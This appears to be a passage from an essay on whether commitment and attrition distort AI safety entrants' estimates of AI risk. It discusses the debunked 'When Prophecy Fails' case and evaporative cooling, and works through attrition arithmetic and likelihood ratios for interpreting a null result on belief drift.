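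The best-known evidence that commitment protects beliefs has recently been discredited. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Three psychologists who infiltrated the group reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when nothing happened, its members kept their faith and began to seek converts. The usual explanation was that people who have made sacrifices for a belief can't bear to give it up. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed records to show that Martin recanted and her group dissolved. Studies of other groups since the book have also mostly found that a failed prophecy weakened conviction.

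People can evidently abandon a belief they have sacrificed a great deal for. But Martin's followers had a date on which they would be proved right or wrong. People who join the AI safety field face slower and more ambiguous evidence, so their careers can more easily influence how they interpret it.

### People who leave

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) offers a different explanation of why a group might become more fanatical after a failed prophecy. If the least convinced members leave first, the average conviction of those who remain rises, even if none of them has changed their mind. The name comes from a way of cooling a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape. Each takes an unusually large amount of energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls. The essay also describes a mailing list on which a few social democrats insulted the libertarians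 until most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, after which the list as a whole was much further left than before.

Kelly's findings undermine Yudkowsky's use of Martin's group as an example, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that case. Kelly also describes a similar distortion in research on failed prophecies, where scholars overestimate how often groups survive because surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones.

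In the earlier attrition example, part of the fall in estimates was hidden because leavers stopped answering the survey. Attrition can also hide the entire fall. Suppose 100 entrants start with an average estimate of 23%, and their log-odds later change by an average of −0.44, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the 20 whose estimates fell furthest leave, and leavers and stayers had the same average at entry, the result is as follows.

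| Group | People | Average change in log-odds | Average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 80 | −0.02 | 23% |
| Left | 20 | −2.12 | 4% |
| Everyone | 100 | −0.44 | 16% |

About 44 of the 80 who stayed had also lowered their estimates, but a survey of those 80 would show no drift because increases among the other 36 almost exactly offset the decreases.

Departures on this scale could hide little more than this. Losing a fifth of entrants is realistic, judging by the fellowship alumni described earlier, but people also leave because of money, family or a better job offer. If leaving depended only partly on how a person's estimate had changed, departures would hide less. Even if it depended entirely on that change, losing a fifth of entrants would hide only about half of a fall of 0.88, and hiding all of it would require almost half of the entrants to leave. Surveying the people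 who left would show whether their departures had hidden a fall.

### How strong a null result is

Before choosing among these explanations, we should ask whether the study could have detected the fall. Suppose it finds a relative drift of −0.1 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.3, which is about what we would expect with 32 people in each group if individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2. The 95% confidence interval, −0.69 to +0.49, excludes a fall of 0.88 but easily includes one of 0.44.

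A likelihood ratio makes the comparison more precise. It divides the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis by its probability under another. For an observed drift x with standard error s, normally distributed errors and a predicted drift d, the ratio in favour of no drift is

exp{[(x − d)² − x²] / 2s²}

With a predicted drift of −0.88, the squared distances are 0.78² = 0.608 and 0.1² = 0.01. Their difference divided by 0.18 is 3.32, and exp(3.32) is about 28. The table shows the same calculation for other versions of the prediction, using the example gap of 1.755.

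| Noise share | Noise removed | Predicted drift | Odds in favour of no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | −1.05 | 140 to 1 |
| 50% | All | −0.88 | 28 to 1 |
| 50% | Half | −0.44 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10% | All | −0.18 | 1 to 1 |

Someone who thought no drift and a drift of −0.88 were equally likely should now be about 97% confident that there is no drift. If the alternative was −0.44, they should be only 64% confident. With 117 people in each group and the same observed change, the odds against −0.44 would be 8.5 to 1, but the study still couldn't distinguish no drift from −0.18.

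Nobody knows the noise share in advance, so the fairest test averages over its plausible values. If the share is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 60% and entrants lose all their noise, finding no drift in the smaller study would be evidence against regression by only about 2.8 to 1. Someone who was 80% confident that some regression would occur should then be 59% confident. They should also expect any regression to be smaller, because if it does occur, the chance that the noise share is below 30% would have risen from 40% to 81%.

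### What a null result refutes

A null result is therefore strong evidence against a combination of four claims: that entrants start well above the reference population, that at least half of the gap is noise, that most of the noise disappears during the study, and that nothing pushes their estimates back up. At least one of these is probably false, but the average change alone doesn't show which. Evidence that entrants learned would rule out the possibility that they had kept their errors, and a survey of those who left could rule out the possibility that their departure hid a fall in the average. The more such checks a study passes, the more strongly a null result counts against the claim that noise makes up much of the gap.

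Finding no drift would count much less against weaker versions of the hypothesis. Error could account for only a tenth of the gap, or it could fade over ten years instead of one. Selection on noise could also be strong, with colleagues' influence offsetting the drift it would otherwise cause.

High estimates can be stable and still be wrong. Two groups with different priors can each keep their conflicting estimates for decades, even though at least one group must be mistaken. The test would also miss an error that everyone in the reference population shares, whether it makes estimates of AI risk too high or too low. A null result would support entrants' estimates more directly if outsiders who studied the same evidence came to agree with them.

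Stable estimates would also not show that entrants are biased. Entrants could reasonably keep their estimates if they knew more, had already discounted them or began with different priors. Suppose someone thinks it three times as likely that entrants had no error to correct as that they had an error of 0.88 whose correction was exactly offset by pressure from colleagues. Both hypotheses predict zero drift, so finding none should leave those odds at three to one. Surveying entrants who work alone or among sceptics could help distinguish the two, since their estimates should fall if pressure from colleagues was keeping other entrants' estimates high.
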